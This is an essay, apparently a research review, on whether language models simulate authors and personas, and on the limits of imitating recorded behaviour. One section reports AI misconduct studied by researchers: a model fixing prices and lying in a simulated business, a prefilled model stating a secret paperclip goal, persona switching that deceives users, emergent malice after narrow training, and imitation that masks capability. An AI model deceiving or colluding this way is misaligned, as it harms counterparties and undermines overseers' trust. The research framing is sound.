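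One objection to both accounts is that predicting a text differs from re-enacting whatever produced it. A language model has to infer a captain's knowledge from the captain's words, whereas a simulation of the captain would start with that knowledge and derive the words. Predicting a text can also be harder than producing it. A puzzle-setter can multiply two large primes and print the product followed by the primes. To predict that text well, a model has to factor the product, which the author never had to do.

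The reply is that the simulator is the whole loop of predicting a token, sampling it and adding it to the context. A single prediction doesn't simulate anything, but repeated sampling produces a history in which each step depends on the last, as in a weather simulation. Even when the knowledge arrives late, Andreas considers its effect on the rest of the text to be the same as if it had been there from the start, because the context constrains the author's beliefs from then on.

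Calling the model a simulator works for an invented captain, whose beliefs exist only in the text. It works less well for a real doctor, who has examined the patient and writes down part of what the examination showed. The model can write a consistent doctor with matching findings, but no examination produced them. The term therefore fits how the model reproduces manner and reasoning, but it misleads readers when the author's words depended on something only the author could observe.

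### The Assistant as a selected character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post on the blog of Anthropic's alignment researchers, extends the idea to current assistants. It argues that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many personas, drawn from the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its data. It also argues that post-training refines one of these, the Assistant, and that chatbot users are mainly dealing with this character. Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing beliefs and goals to the model, but think attributing them to the Assistant is as sensible as attributing them to the people in a novel.

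Marks and colleagues draw part of their evidence from narrow training. Models that researchers had trained to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests also began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues argue that a malicious character might write such code unprompted, so training on it makes a malicious Assistant more probable. When the request itself asks for insecure code, training on the same code does not produce general malice. Their account fits this result too, because the request explains the code, so the code is no longer much evidence about the character.

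Training a model on facts about a character can have the same effect as training it on examples of the character's behavior. Researchers trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training had included no examples of this.

Other evidence comes from odd behaviour. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues also prefilled Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the start of a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a common goal of runaway AIs in fiction. They find it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged this goal. The completion is good evidence that the model draws on fiction when somebody else's words imply a villain,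 but much weaker evidence about what Claude would do without those words.

Evidence from inside the networks supports the same view. In a study of GPT-4o that Marks and colleagues cite, the internal feature that most strongly controlled the spread of bad behaviour after narrow training was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Another study found a direction in the model's internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters, and this direction also exists in the base models. But a small share of features, under 1% in one comparison, exist only in the post-trained model, and many of these relate to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions. Marks and colleagues also warn that reused features may be easier to find than new ones.

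The account has trouble explaining mistakes that no person would make. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered that this was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was true. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the model trying to portray the Assistant and doing it badly, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. That may well be correct, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any behaviour that doesn't fit a human-like character could count as a bad performance.

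### Agency outside the persona

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all of the system's goal-directed behaviour. In a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations to increase its profits. If the Assistant did this, making the system safer requires changing the Assistant's character, but that may not be enough if something else in the model did it.

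Views differ on how much agency the model has apart from the character it writes. At one end is the "shoggoth", a tentacled monster that stands for a model with alien aims of its own, which wears the Assistant as a mask and might one day take it off. At the other end, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. In between, post-training might give the model some simple machinery for choosing which persona speaks. For example, developers might train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a liar, or it could learn to switch from Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Bob truthfully says that he doesn't know, so the system deceives the user though neither character lies.

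Two observations bear on these views. First, without the chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 continued "Please write me a poem about cats" as though it were part of a file of computer code. A base model behaves this way, and the result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the shoggoth. Second, Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that promised a dice problem if a coin came up heads and a request for a program to poison a city's water if it came up tails. The message stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which prefers the dice problem, continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variants, it generally favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task, whereas its base model typically produced that outcome close to 50% of the time.

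The coin is in the user's turn, which the Assistant does not write. The model itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, or the model may have learned to expect stories to turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Marks and colleagues do not think their observations show which explanation is correct.

Reinforcement learning is the main reason to expect agency in the model itself. A chess program trained to predict grandmasters' moves and one trained by playing for wins may both seem to be trying to win, but only the first is trained to reproduce grandmasters' typical mistakes. Reinforcement learning makes a language model more like the second program. Janus's argument against a hidden player also assumes that training doesn't sample the model's output and score it, which reinforcement learning does. Shanahan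 and colleagues restricted their account to base models.

Marks and colleagues accept that agency can arise without a persona, as in networks that started from random weights and became superhuman at chess and go without seeing a human game. They reply that a language model doesn't start post-training with random weights. It can already portray people who pursue goals, and adapting that ability is probably easier than building a new one, especially since post-training mostly aims for behaviour that a helpful person might show.

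They also report mixed evidence for the view that post-training mainly draws out what a model can already do. One study found that models struggle to learn new encryption schemes, while another found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. They expect this second argument to weaken as developers do more post-training, though they did not find that personas became a worse guide to behaviour during 2025. Their reply is a reasonable bet about what is easier to learn, but it is less reassuring about tasks that no human character has ever performed, such as running hundreds of factories directly. They name this as a case where the persona account might fail.

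### When does a model count as simulating something?

In all these arguments people say that a model simulates a character without saying what it would take for it to fail. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, proposes a criterion called causal abstractive simulation. It brings in an observer, who has a causal model of the thing to be simulated and a way of reading the language model's output as states of that thing. The language model simulates the thing for that observer if

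M_O(Pr_O) = τ_O(M_L(Pr_L)).

The left side is the distribution of outcomes that the observer's own model predicts. On the right, M_L(Pr_L) is the distribution of the language model's outputs, given the prompts that the observer would use, and τ_O translates those outputs into outcomes. The two sides rarely match exactly, so Simmons also allows an approximate version, in which the distance between them must be small.

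In Simmons's example of a fair coin, a language model gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49. If the sampler always picks the most likely token, every toss comes up heads, and the distance from a fair coin is 0.5, the maximum. If the sampler draws at random according to these probabilities, the distance is about 0.01. The weights are the same in both cases, so whether the system simulates a coin depends partly on the sampler. It also depends on the observer. If the model answers "H" or "T", someone who recognises only the full words won't count it as simulating a coin until they accept the abbreviations.

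Simmons assumes the criterion without arguing for it. These examples leave out interventions on the coin, so they compare only how often each result occurs. For a simulated captain, an observer would also need a causal model of how such a captain behaves. The observer would then have to change the captain's circumstances, for instance by closing the harbour, and see whether the text changed as the causal model predicts. For a character with goals, this is close to the test that Kenton and colleagues use for agents.

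Even the simple version applies to the coin that Marks and colleagues used. The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave heads and tails about equal probability, so for most observers it simulated a fair coin reasonably well. The post-trained model gave heads 88% and tails 1%, which become about 99% and 1% when other continuations are excluded. The post-trained model is therefore about 0.49 from a fair coin, nearly as far as the sampler that always outputs heads.

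## What does text written by people reveal about how to act?

A base model can write about a captain who heads for another port when the harbour closes, because people have written a lot about what they do when their plans fail. A reader can learn a lot about a person from what they wrote, but less about how to act, because people rely on things they don't write down and the reader may not continue as the writer would have.

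### Working out who is writing

Some programs infer the author in a separate step before predicting. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) describes one with a different model for each level of chess skill. It adds up the log-loss of the player's moves so far under each model, assumes the player is at the level with the lowest total, and predicts the next moves with only that level's model. A Bayesian reader would average over the levels, but after enough moves one level has nearly all the probability, so the two methods make nearly the same predictions.

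A language model has to learn this step from the text. Andreas used the invented encyclopaedia to test whether it can. One third of the encyclopaedia's authors believe a set of propositions A, one third believe a different set B, and one third believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article is a list of ten propositions by a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small neural network on them, without labelling the articles by author.

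Suppose that A and B are equally large and share no propositions, so an author who believes everything draws from A half the time. After reading one proposition from A, an ideal reader would assign a probability of 2/3 to an A-type author. After five in a row, that probability would be 32/33, or about 97%.

Of the network's own articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an author who believes everything, which is close to what this reasoning predicts. Andreas also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a trait off a network's internal state. Using the state at the fifth token, the probe identified the author's type in new articles 98% of the time. If each proposition is one token, an ideal reader could do no better, because in one article in 48 the author believes everything but happens to draw the first five propositions from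 one side.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Andreas also set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles. The network then produced A-type text 89% of the time. He describes an older experiment that found the same pattern in real text. A network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, without their star ratings, had one neuron whose value predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Fixing that value controlled whether the network wrote praise or complaint.

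### Traits of authors inside larger models

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for representations of authors' politics in three chat models with about seven billion parameters each. They asked each model to write a statement as each of 552 American politicians and recorded the activity of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They fitted probes to this activity to predict each politician's position on a liberal-to-conservative scale that political scientists calculate from votes in Congress. For those left out of the fitting, predictions from the best single head in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the politicians' positions on that scale, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

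The prompts named the politicians, so the models could have recalled their politics instead of inferring anything. But the same probes, which Kim and colleagues had fitted only to politicians, also predicted the slant of news outlets, with a correlation of about 0.80 in one model. When they adjusted the relevant heads, the models' text became more liberal or more conservative. This is good evidence that the models have a general representation of political outlook and that it affects what they write.

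In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model that imitates a weak author loses access to what a stronger one would know. They studied Maia-2, a network that takes a chess position and the players' ratings and predicts the move a person would make, including mistakes. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. Probes then used the network's internal state to predict whether each of 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, was present. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating.

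Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns the internal state into a move. In new positions, the share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Most of the gain remained when they trained the layer only on internal states from the highest rating. This shows that the network had most of what it needed to play well while it was playing badly. Weak play is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the information to play well, because it may be imitating a weak player. Since they trained the layer on the right answers, the result does not show that the rating normally has its effect in that layer.

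A model's output can also fail to reflect what it knows even when nobody has asked it to write as a weak author. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave language models German texts and asked whether a human or an AI had written each one. Probes of the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. Experiments that change an internal trait and measure the effect on the output are therefore better evidence than probes alone.

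Some of the authors in a model's training text are fictional. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied the internal features behind emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model malicious more broadly. Amplifying a single such feature in well-behaved models produced harmful behaviour in up to 62% of cases. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that matched these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fiction is therefore a likely source of the features, but testing this conclusively would require training a model without such stories.

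### A prompt as a claim about the author

If a model continues a text as its likely author would, a prompt works partly by changing which authors are likely. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes prompting as conditioning on the prompt "existing in the world". It compares the process of collecting training text to a camera. In this comparison, the model has learned what the camera tends to record, and a prompt fixes part of the picture.

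When prompted with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend), GPT-3.5 wrote that unfortunately there was no single solution. When "ARC Technical Report" was added before the title (ARC is an alignment research group), the model wrote that the report presented a full solution and began to outline one. These are two samples from a model that had already had some post-training, so they only illustrate the idea.

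The second text only claims to contain a solution, and Hubinger and colleagues consider this the central difficulty. A prompt can provide an observation, such as a page with an expert's name on it, but it cannot guarantee that an expert wrote the page. Suppose that cardiologists wrote 70% of the web pages headed "Advice from a cardiologist" and impostors wrote the rest. The cardiologists give the right dose 90% of the time, and the impostors 40% of the time. A model that predicts these pages perfectly will give the right dose 75% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4). It can do better only if the prompt contains something that impostors seldom write.

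Hubinger and colleagues also think it implausible that a capable model simulates only the author, because what people write depends on what is happening around them. If a text says that Evan Hubinger is leaving the San Francisco Bay Area, a model that knows little about him may infer that he is going home to his family, while one that knows he grew up there may infer that there has been an earthquake. A model that infers the author therefore also infers the author's circumstances, probably in less detail the further they are from the text.

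Andreas reports a larger test of prompts, using questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were truthful. A prompt that attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had thought carefully about them, raised this to about 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained any information about the test questions, so the model could evidently have given many more true answers than it did with the ordinary prompt.

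Web addresses make the claim about the source explicit. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's web address above its text for the first 90% of pre-training and left it out for the rest. They then tested the model on common-sense questions with different addresses in the prompt:

| Address in the prompt | Correct answers |
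|---|---|
| None | 54.7% |
| 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts | 53.6% |
| Fact Monster, a trivia site | 60.9% |

Made-up addresses such as factquizmaster.com helped too. But a model with ordinary pre-training gained an average of only 0.1 percentage points in accuracy from such addresses over ten tests, so a label helps little unless the model has seen what kind of text goes with it.

Later work supports only part of this. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) could not fully reproduce the original results and found that training with addresses improved test scores only when the prompt included five worked examples. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) also found a benefit only for long prompts. This is probably because a model that always sees the source during training gets less practice at inferring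 it, and a short prompt contains few clues to the source. The label's level of detail also matters. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), detailed labels let a model reach the usual performance with 60 billion training tokens instead of 100 billion, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference.

Telling an assistant that it is an expert has mixed effects. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that such prompts lowered scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions in all four subject areas, and that the shortest prompt lowered them least. It also found that on open-ended tasks, the prompts improved writing and information extraction but worsened coding. Text that sounds like an expert's is not always more accurate, and an instruction to be an expert may not closely resemble how experts' writing usually begins.

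When prompted, models are also worse at imitating one person's style than at saying what a kind of author would say. *PersonalBench* (2026) tested four ways of prompting a model to write like a given author. The results differed between target authors, so the prompts had some effect. But on a measure of stylistic similarity, the imitations scored about 0.50 against real human writing, while texts by two different people scored 0.63 and texts by the same person scored 0.76. The imitations were therefore less like their targets' writing than an unrelated person's writing would be.

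### Actions without their reasons

Even a perfect guess about the author may leave out what the author knew. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, imagine a stock trader who can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall, perhaps from private data. The trader buys before a rise, sells before a fall, and makes a profit every time.

The record contains only the trades and their results. If rises and falls are equally common, half the entries read "buy, profit" and the other half "sell, profit". A model trained on this record will correctly give buying and selling a probability of one half each and predict that a profit follows either. Someone who uses the model to trade will buy or sell at random and lose money half the time. The model will still predict a profit after every trade, because every trade in its training data made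 one.

More records would not help, because they would also leave out why people acted as they did. A larger model would not help either, because the predictions are already as good as the records allow. Ortega and colleagues write that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions".

Most records are less extreme. Douglas and colleagues built a game in which a player sets 15 switches to open a padlock. The correct positions of the first ten switches are the same in every game, but those of the last five change. The recorded experts always know the whole code. A model can learn the first ten positions from their games, but for the last five it learns only that experts get them right. Advice in ordinary writing is often like this. A model can learn from repair manuals how to remove a boiler's cover, but not which part has failed in a particular boiler.

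Missing reasons also affect prompts that ask for a successful outcome. Ortega and colleagues warn that choosing a goal and then conditioning on it gives false evidence about hidden circumstances. Suppose anglers on a well-stocked lake catch plenty with a simple line, while those on a poor lake need nets and patience. A prompt that begins "How I caught forty fish" makes the well-stocked lake more probable, so the model will recommend the simple line. But the prompt doesn't change how many fish are in the reader's lake, so this advice will be wrong if that lake is poor.

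### How other players would have gone on

A record can mislead even when nothing is hidden. In another example by Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best plan. Any sequence that begins with a heart wins with probability one half. A player who begins with a diamond and later chooses a heart loses.

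Suppose that a model learns from players who choose every card at random.

| First card | Share of all games | Chance of winning from there | Wins as a share of all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Heart | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Someone now asks the model for the moves of a winner. Among the winning games, the share that opened with a diamond is

P(diamond | win) = (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3.

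The model will therefore open with a heart two times out of three. This matches how often past winners did so, but it is a poor way to play. If the model opens with a diamond, it will keep choosing diamonds, because no other sequence won after that opening, and it will win every time. It opens this way in only a third of games because the random players usually lost after doing so. Overall it wins 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2, or two games in three. This is better than the random players' three in eight, but the model could win every game by always opening with a diamond.

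Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The model picks its present action as if a less competent player were going to make the later choices. To measure it, they compare a policy π with the policy G(π) that results from conditioning on a win:

κ(π) = Σ_s D_KL( G(π)(a | s) ‖ π(a | s) ).

Here s runs over the situations in the game, a is the action, and D_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when they are the same. In the first round of the card game, the difference between one third and one half contributes about 0.06.

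The effect should be largest for plans that succeed only if every step is right. A sharp chess opening may lose for most club players but win for someone who knows the next ten moves, so a model trained mostly on club games will avoid it. Specifying a strong player in the prompt helps if the training data includes enough games by strong players and the model can distinguish them from the others.

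Douglas and colleagues also trained a small model on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses and had it play an opponent that moved at random. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, the model averaged 0.57 when it moved first. Asking it for a winner's moves raised this to 0.71, and further training on its own games raised it to 0.83. Perfect play would score much higher than 0.71 against a random opponent. Incoherence may not explain the whole gap, though, because the small model may also have made ordinary prediction errors.

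### Learning to experiment from a record

Despite these limits, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a model trained only on records can deal with a situation whose causes nobody recorded, if the records show people finding things out. They asked whether someone could become a scientist by reading about earlier experiments and then carrying out new ones.

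One experiment used a small simulated world of five variables, A to E, in which some variables affect others. The pattern of causes changes in every episode. In the recorded episodes, an expert first sets each variable in turn and watches what happens to the rest. The expert then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and uses what it found to reach that goal. A network learned to imitate the expert purely by predicting its actions.

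D never influenced E in the training records, even indirectly, but in the test it was the strongest influence. A network that had only memorised which variables matter would have failed, but this one experimented, discovered D's influence and earned close to the highest possible reward. It also matched the expert's choices better than several simpler rules did, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E. In a version with ten variables, where a cue marked five as relevant, the network learned to experiment on just those five, including in combinations it had never seen.

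Lampinen and colleagues then tested a language model with 70 billion parameters and no post-training. In a text game, an object earned a reward if it was unique in colour, shape or texture, and the model had to discover by experiment which of the three counted. The researchers tested the model on one property after giving it a prompt with four example games in which only the other two counted. The model could handle the new property only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. They had chosen examples that led to good performance on the other two properties, so this result shows only what the model can do with a carefully chosen prompt.

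These findings are compatible with the stock trader example because the trader started with information that the record leaves out, while the expert in the five-variable world had to obtain it through actions whose results are in the record. An imitator can repeat those experiments and get results that are true of its own situation. Lampinen and colleagues add that much of the web is similar, since scientific papers and accounts of debugging describe what people tried, what happened and why. They do not claim that hidden causes are no longer a problem, and their worlds were small, with few possible experiments.

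A later test suggests that the ability is still unreliable. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) found that, without guidance, agents built on language models frequently failed to explore systematically. They showed signs of confirmation bias, and they often saw that two quantities were related without working out the formula. Structured guidance consistently improved their results. This fits with the 2023 experiment, where models needed explanations, and suggests that models have learned how to investigate but often do so only when something in the context prompts them to.

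### When the record is enough

The condition for safe imitation can be stated exactly. Let h be the text so far, a the author's next action and θ the hidden information. Imitation is free of the stock trader's problem if

P(θ | h, a) = P(θ | h),

which means that anyone who has read h learns nothing more about θ from seeing what the author did next. This holds if the author relied only on what is in the text. According to Ortega and colleagues, it holds nearly enough whenever the observations are rich enough to give the hidden facts away. A driver's choice to brake reveals little to someone who can already see the red light.

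Chess nearly meets the condition because both players can see the whole board. But as the card game shows, a model that imitates chess players can still choose the wrong move if the right one works only when followed by moves that most of those players would not have found. So the record must also come from people who would continue the game as the reader will, or contain enough signs of skill for the model to identify the players who would.

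Medical notes only partly meet the condition. If a doctor writes down the examination findings and then the diagnosis, a model can learn to infer the diagnosis from the findings, and can do the same with findings that a real doctor supplies. If the notes begin with the diagnosis, the model has to predict it without having seen the findings.

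## What happens when a model treats its own words as evidence?

A model that starts a patient's notes by writing a diagnosis may then treat its own guess as a doctor's. If so, it will report findings that fit the diagnosis and predict that the matching treatment will work. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake self-delusion, or auto-suggestive delusion, and derive it from a game with two boxes.

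### A prize and a frog

One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. Write θ for the number of the box with the prize, a for the box that a player opens, and o for what the player finds. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. In symbols,

P(θ = 1) = P(θ = 2) = 1/2,

P(a | θ) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise,

P(prize | θ, a) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise.

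A model learns from records of the expert's games, which list a and o but leave out θ. It starts as a spectator. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. The expert then opens box 1, and Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1.

The model is now certain that the expert will find the prize, and it is right, because this expert never misses.

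Now suppose the model plays. It still gives each box a probability of 1/2, so sampling an action amounts to tossing a coin. If the model conditions on the sampled choice, the calculation is the same as before, and it becomes certain that the prize is in whichever box it picked. Half the time, it will find a frog there instead. It gave that outcome a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule is undefined, because applying it would mean dividing zero by zero.

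The error lies in P(a | θ), which describes how an informed expert chooses. The coin picks box 1 half the time wherever the prize is. An intervention puts the coin's probability in the expert's place:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2.

The chance of a prize is then 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2, or 1/2, which is correct.

The same difference appears once the box is open and the model knows o. The two ways of updating are

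conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a),

intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

Only the factor P(a | θ) drops out. The action still appears in P(o | θ, a), because what the model finds depends on which box it opened. A player who opens box 1 and sees a frog learns where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn from the effects of its actions but never from the actions themselves.

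The argument depends on θ being hidden from the model and fixed before it chooses. If the boxes have glass lids, the model sees θ before it chooses, and conditioning and intervention give the same answer. If instead somebody fills the boxes after the choice and always puts the prize in the chosen one, the model is right to be certain, because its choice causes the arrangement. As with the bananas and migraines, the records would look the same whether the boxes were filled before or after the choice.

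Self-delusion is therefore different from an ordinary prediction error, since the model in the game, like the one that learned from the stock trader, already predicts the expert perfectly. Engineers who design controllers rarely have this problem, because they treat an action as a setting they choose rather than a random event inside the model. Ortega and colleagues also mention a parallel in the brain, where the motor system sends copies of its commands to the sensory system, which can then discount the effects of the body's own movements. Some neuroscientists think this is why people can't tickle themselves.

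Douglas and colleagues later proposed a measure of delusion,

λ = D_KL( P(a | θ) ‖ P(a) ),

which is the distance from the predictor's choice to the choice of someone who knows θ. In the box game it comes to one bit. But a player who tosses the coin and remains properly unsure about the prize gets the same score, since that player's choices are just as random. The measure shows how much the expert knew that the predictor does not, and so how much room there is for delusion. It doesn't show whether the delusion has occurred.

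### A failed pull that raises confidence

The box game ends after one move, so Ortega and colleagues use a multi-armed bandit to study a longer run. This is a slot machine with several arms that pay out at different rates. The best of their five arms pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model imitates this expert without knowing which arm is best.

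Suppose that the model starts by pulling arm 3 and gets nothing. Each hypothesis about the best arm gets a weight, which is the product of the numbers in its row:

| Hypothesis | Starting belief | Chance that the expert pulls arm 3 | Chance that arm 3 pays nothing | Weight under conditioning | Weight under intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 3 is best | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.030 | 0.05 |
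| One particular other arm is best | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.015 | 0.15 |

With four other arms, conditioning gives a belief in arm 3 of 0.030 / (0.030 + 4 × 0.015), which is 1/3. Intervention leaves out the column about the expert and gives 0.05 / (0.05 + 4 × 0.15), or about 0.08.

The belief in arm 3 started at 0.2, so a model that conditions has become more confident in the arm after pulling it and losing. Counting the pull as an expert's makes arm 3 six times as likely relative to any other arm, and the missing reward only divides that by three, so each failure doubles the odds. After five failures in a row, the belief in arm 3 is 89% under conditioning and 0.1% under intervention.

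Ortega and colleagues printed three runs of twenty rounds for each method, with arm 1 as the best arm.

| Method | Run | What happened | Pulls of the best arm in the last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 1 | Pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds | 0 |
| Conditioning | 2 | Pulled arm 1 in every round from the sixth | 10 |
| Conditioning | 3 | Tried four arms, then mostly pulled arm 2 | 0 |
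| Intervention | 1 | Tried four arms, then mostly pulled arm 1 | 9 |
| Intervention | 2 | Tried all five arms, then mostly pulled arm 1 | 8 |
| Intervention | 3 | Tried four arms, then mostly pulled arm 1 | 8 |

Six runs are only an illustration, and these don't seem to match the stated probabilities. A model that samples from those probabilities never chooses an arm with probability above 0.6, because the expert doesn't. It would therefore pull arm 3 18 times in a row, as in the first run, at most about once in 10,000 attempts. The printed runs probably come from a version that follows its beliefs more strictly than the imitated expert would.

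The contrast doesn't depend on this detail. A wrong arm gives a reward once in four pulls on average. If the model conditions on its own pulls, four pulls with one reward multiply the odds in the arm's favour by 144 (6⁴ for the pulls, 3 for the reward and 1/27 for the three failures). So a model that has settled on a wrong arm tends to grow more certain of it the longer it plays, even though it observes every reward.

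### The statistician's simulated data

The argument predates large language models. In *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009), Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun described a statistician who fits a model to data and then uses it to simulate more. She would never add the simulated data to her evidence, since they only reflect what she already believes. But suppose the source of the data receives her simulated value, and its next output depends on it. She now needs the value to interpret that output, although the value itself is still not evidence about the source. Marking the value as an intervention lets her use it to interpret the output without treating it as evidence, which standard conditioning doesn't allow.

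One experiment simulated an agent that exchanges zeros and ones with one of two possible environments. In the first environment, the right behaviour is to output a one 90% of the time, and the environment returns a one 60% of the time. In the second, these figures apply to zeros. Observing a one multiplies the odds of the first environment by 1.5, but an agent that counts its own output as evidence multiplies them by nine when it outputs a one. A single output then outweighs five observations. In the simulations, the agent that conditioned on its outputs sometimes settled on the wrong environment, while the agent that treated them as interventions always found the right one.

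Ortega and Braun called their method the Bayesian control rule. It starts from a set of experts, numbered m, each suited to one possible environment, and chooses the next action by

P(a_{t+1} | do(a_1), o_1, …, do(a_t), o_t) = Σ_m P(a_{t+1} | m, a_1, o_1, …, a_t, o_t) P(m | do(a_1), o_1, …, do(a_t), o_t).

This is an average of what the experts would do, weighted by how probable each environment is. The weights change with the agent's observations but not with its own actions.

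*A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2010) gives two conditions under which this rule ends up copying the right expert. First, the evidence for each hypothesis must not vary too much around its average. Second, if two hypotheses make the same predictions for as long as the agent behaves correctly, they must also recommend the same behaviour, because otherwise the agent could never tell them apart from what it sees.

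The rule avoids self-delusion, but it can be slow to learn. Suppose that a reward comes only after ten presses of button A in a row, or only after ten presses of button B, and the agent doesn't know which. A planner would press A ten times and then, if necessary, B ten times. An agent following the control rule chooses afresh at every step and has no reason to prefer either button until a reward arrives, so it needs about 2¹⁰ (1,024) presses. In a simulation with ten slot-machine levers, the rule eventually did as well as a method that plans its exploration in advance, but it earned less in the early rounds.

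The rule generalises an idea from 1933, when William Thompson asked how to compare two drugs while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. He proposed that if the evidence so far gives a drug a 70% chance of being the better one, 70% of the next patients should get it. In this method, now called Thompson sampling, an agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, point out that this is the same as sampling an action from the weighted average above. They add that an agent can be surprised by what it observes but not by its own past choices.

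When a language model samples its next word, it is in effect guessing the hidden facts and writing what someone who knew them would write. *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, treats this as a fault. The post gives the example of a person who knows more than the model and so rarely needs to ask questions. A model that imitates this person will ask just as rarely, guess the missing facts, and act as confidently as if it had observed them.

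Thompson's doctors also act on a guess, but they keep it out of their records and correct it with results from later patients. This is reasonable when the stakes of each trial are modest and more trials will follow, but much less so when a model answers a question only once, because the reader gets the guess as a statement of fact. Even a single word can mislead the reader this way, before the model has conditioned on anything it wrote. The model makes a further error, self-delusion, when it treats its guess as confirmed.

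### The second of four words

The statistician's problem has the same structure as the four-word example for language models. A person supplies the words x_1 and x_3, the model writes x_2, and the model must then predict x_4. If a person had written all three earlier words, the correct prediction would be

P(x_4 | x_1, x_2, x_3) = ∫ P(x_4 | θ, x_1, x_2, x_3) P(θ | x_1, x_2, x_3) dθ,

where the integral averages over everything that the person might know or intend, and

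P(θ | x_1, x_2, x_3) ∝ P(x_3 | θ, x_1, x_2) P(x_2 | θ, x_1) P(x_1 | θ) P(θ).

All three words count as evidence about θ. When the model has written x_2 itself, Ortega and colleagues replace this belief with

P(θ | x_1, do(x_2), x_3) ∝ P(x_3 | θ, x_1, x_2) P(x_1 | θ) P(θ).

The factor P(x_2 | θ, x_1) is gone, just as P(a | θ) was in the box game. The word x_2 still appears in the factor for x_3, because the person was replying to it. The prediction for x_4 uses the new belief and is otherwise the same. In general, then,

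P(x_4 | x_1, x_2, x_3) ≠ P(x_4 | x_1, do(x_2), x_3).

Some invented numbers show how large the gap can be. A canteen serves tacos on half of all days and burgers on the other half. A customer who can see the menu types "Today:", the model writes "tacos", and the customer types "Really?". In the model's training text, people are equally likely to write "Today:" on taco days and burger days. They follow it with "tacos" 90% of the time on taco days and 10% on burger days. They reply "Really?" to "tacos" 20% of the time on taco days and 60% on burger days.

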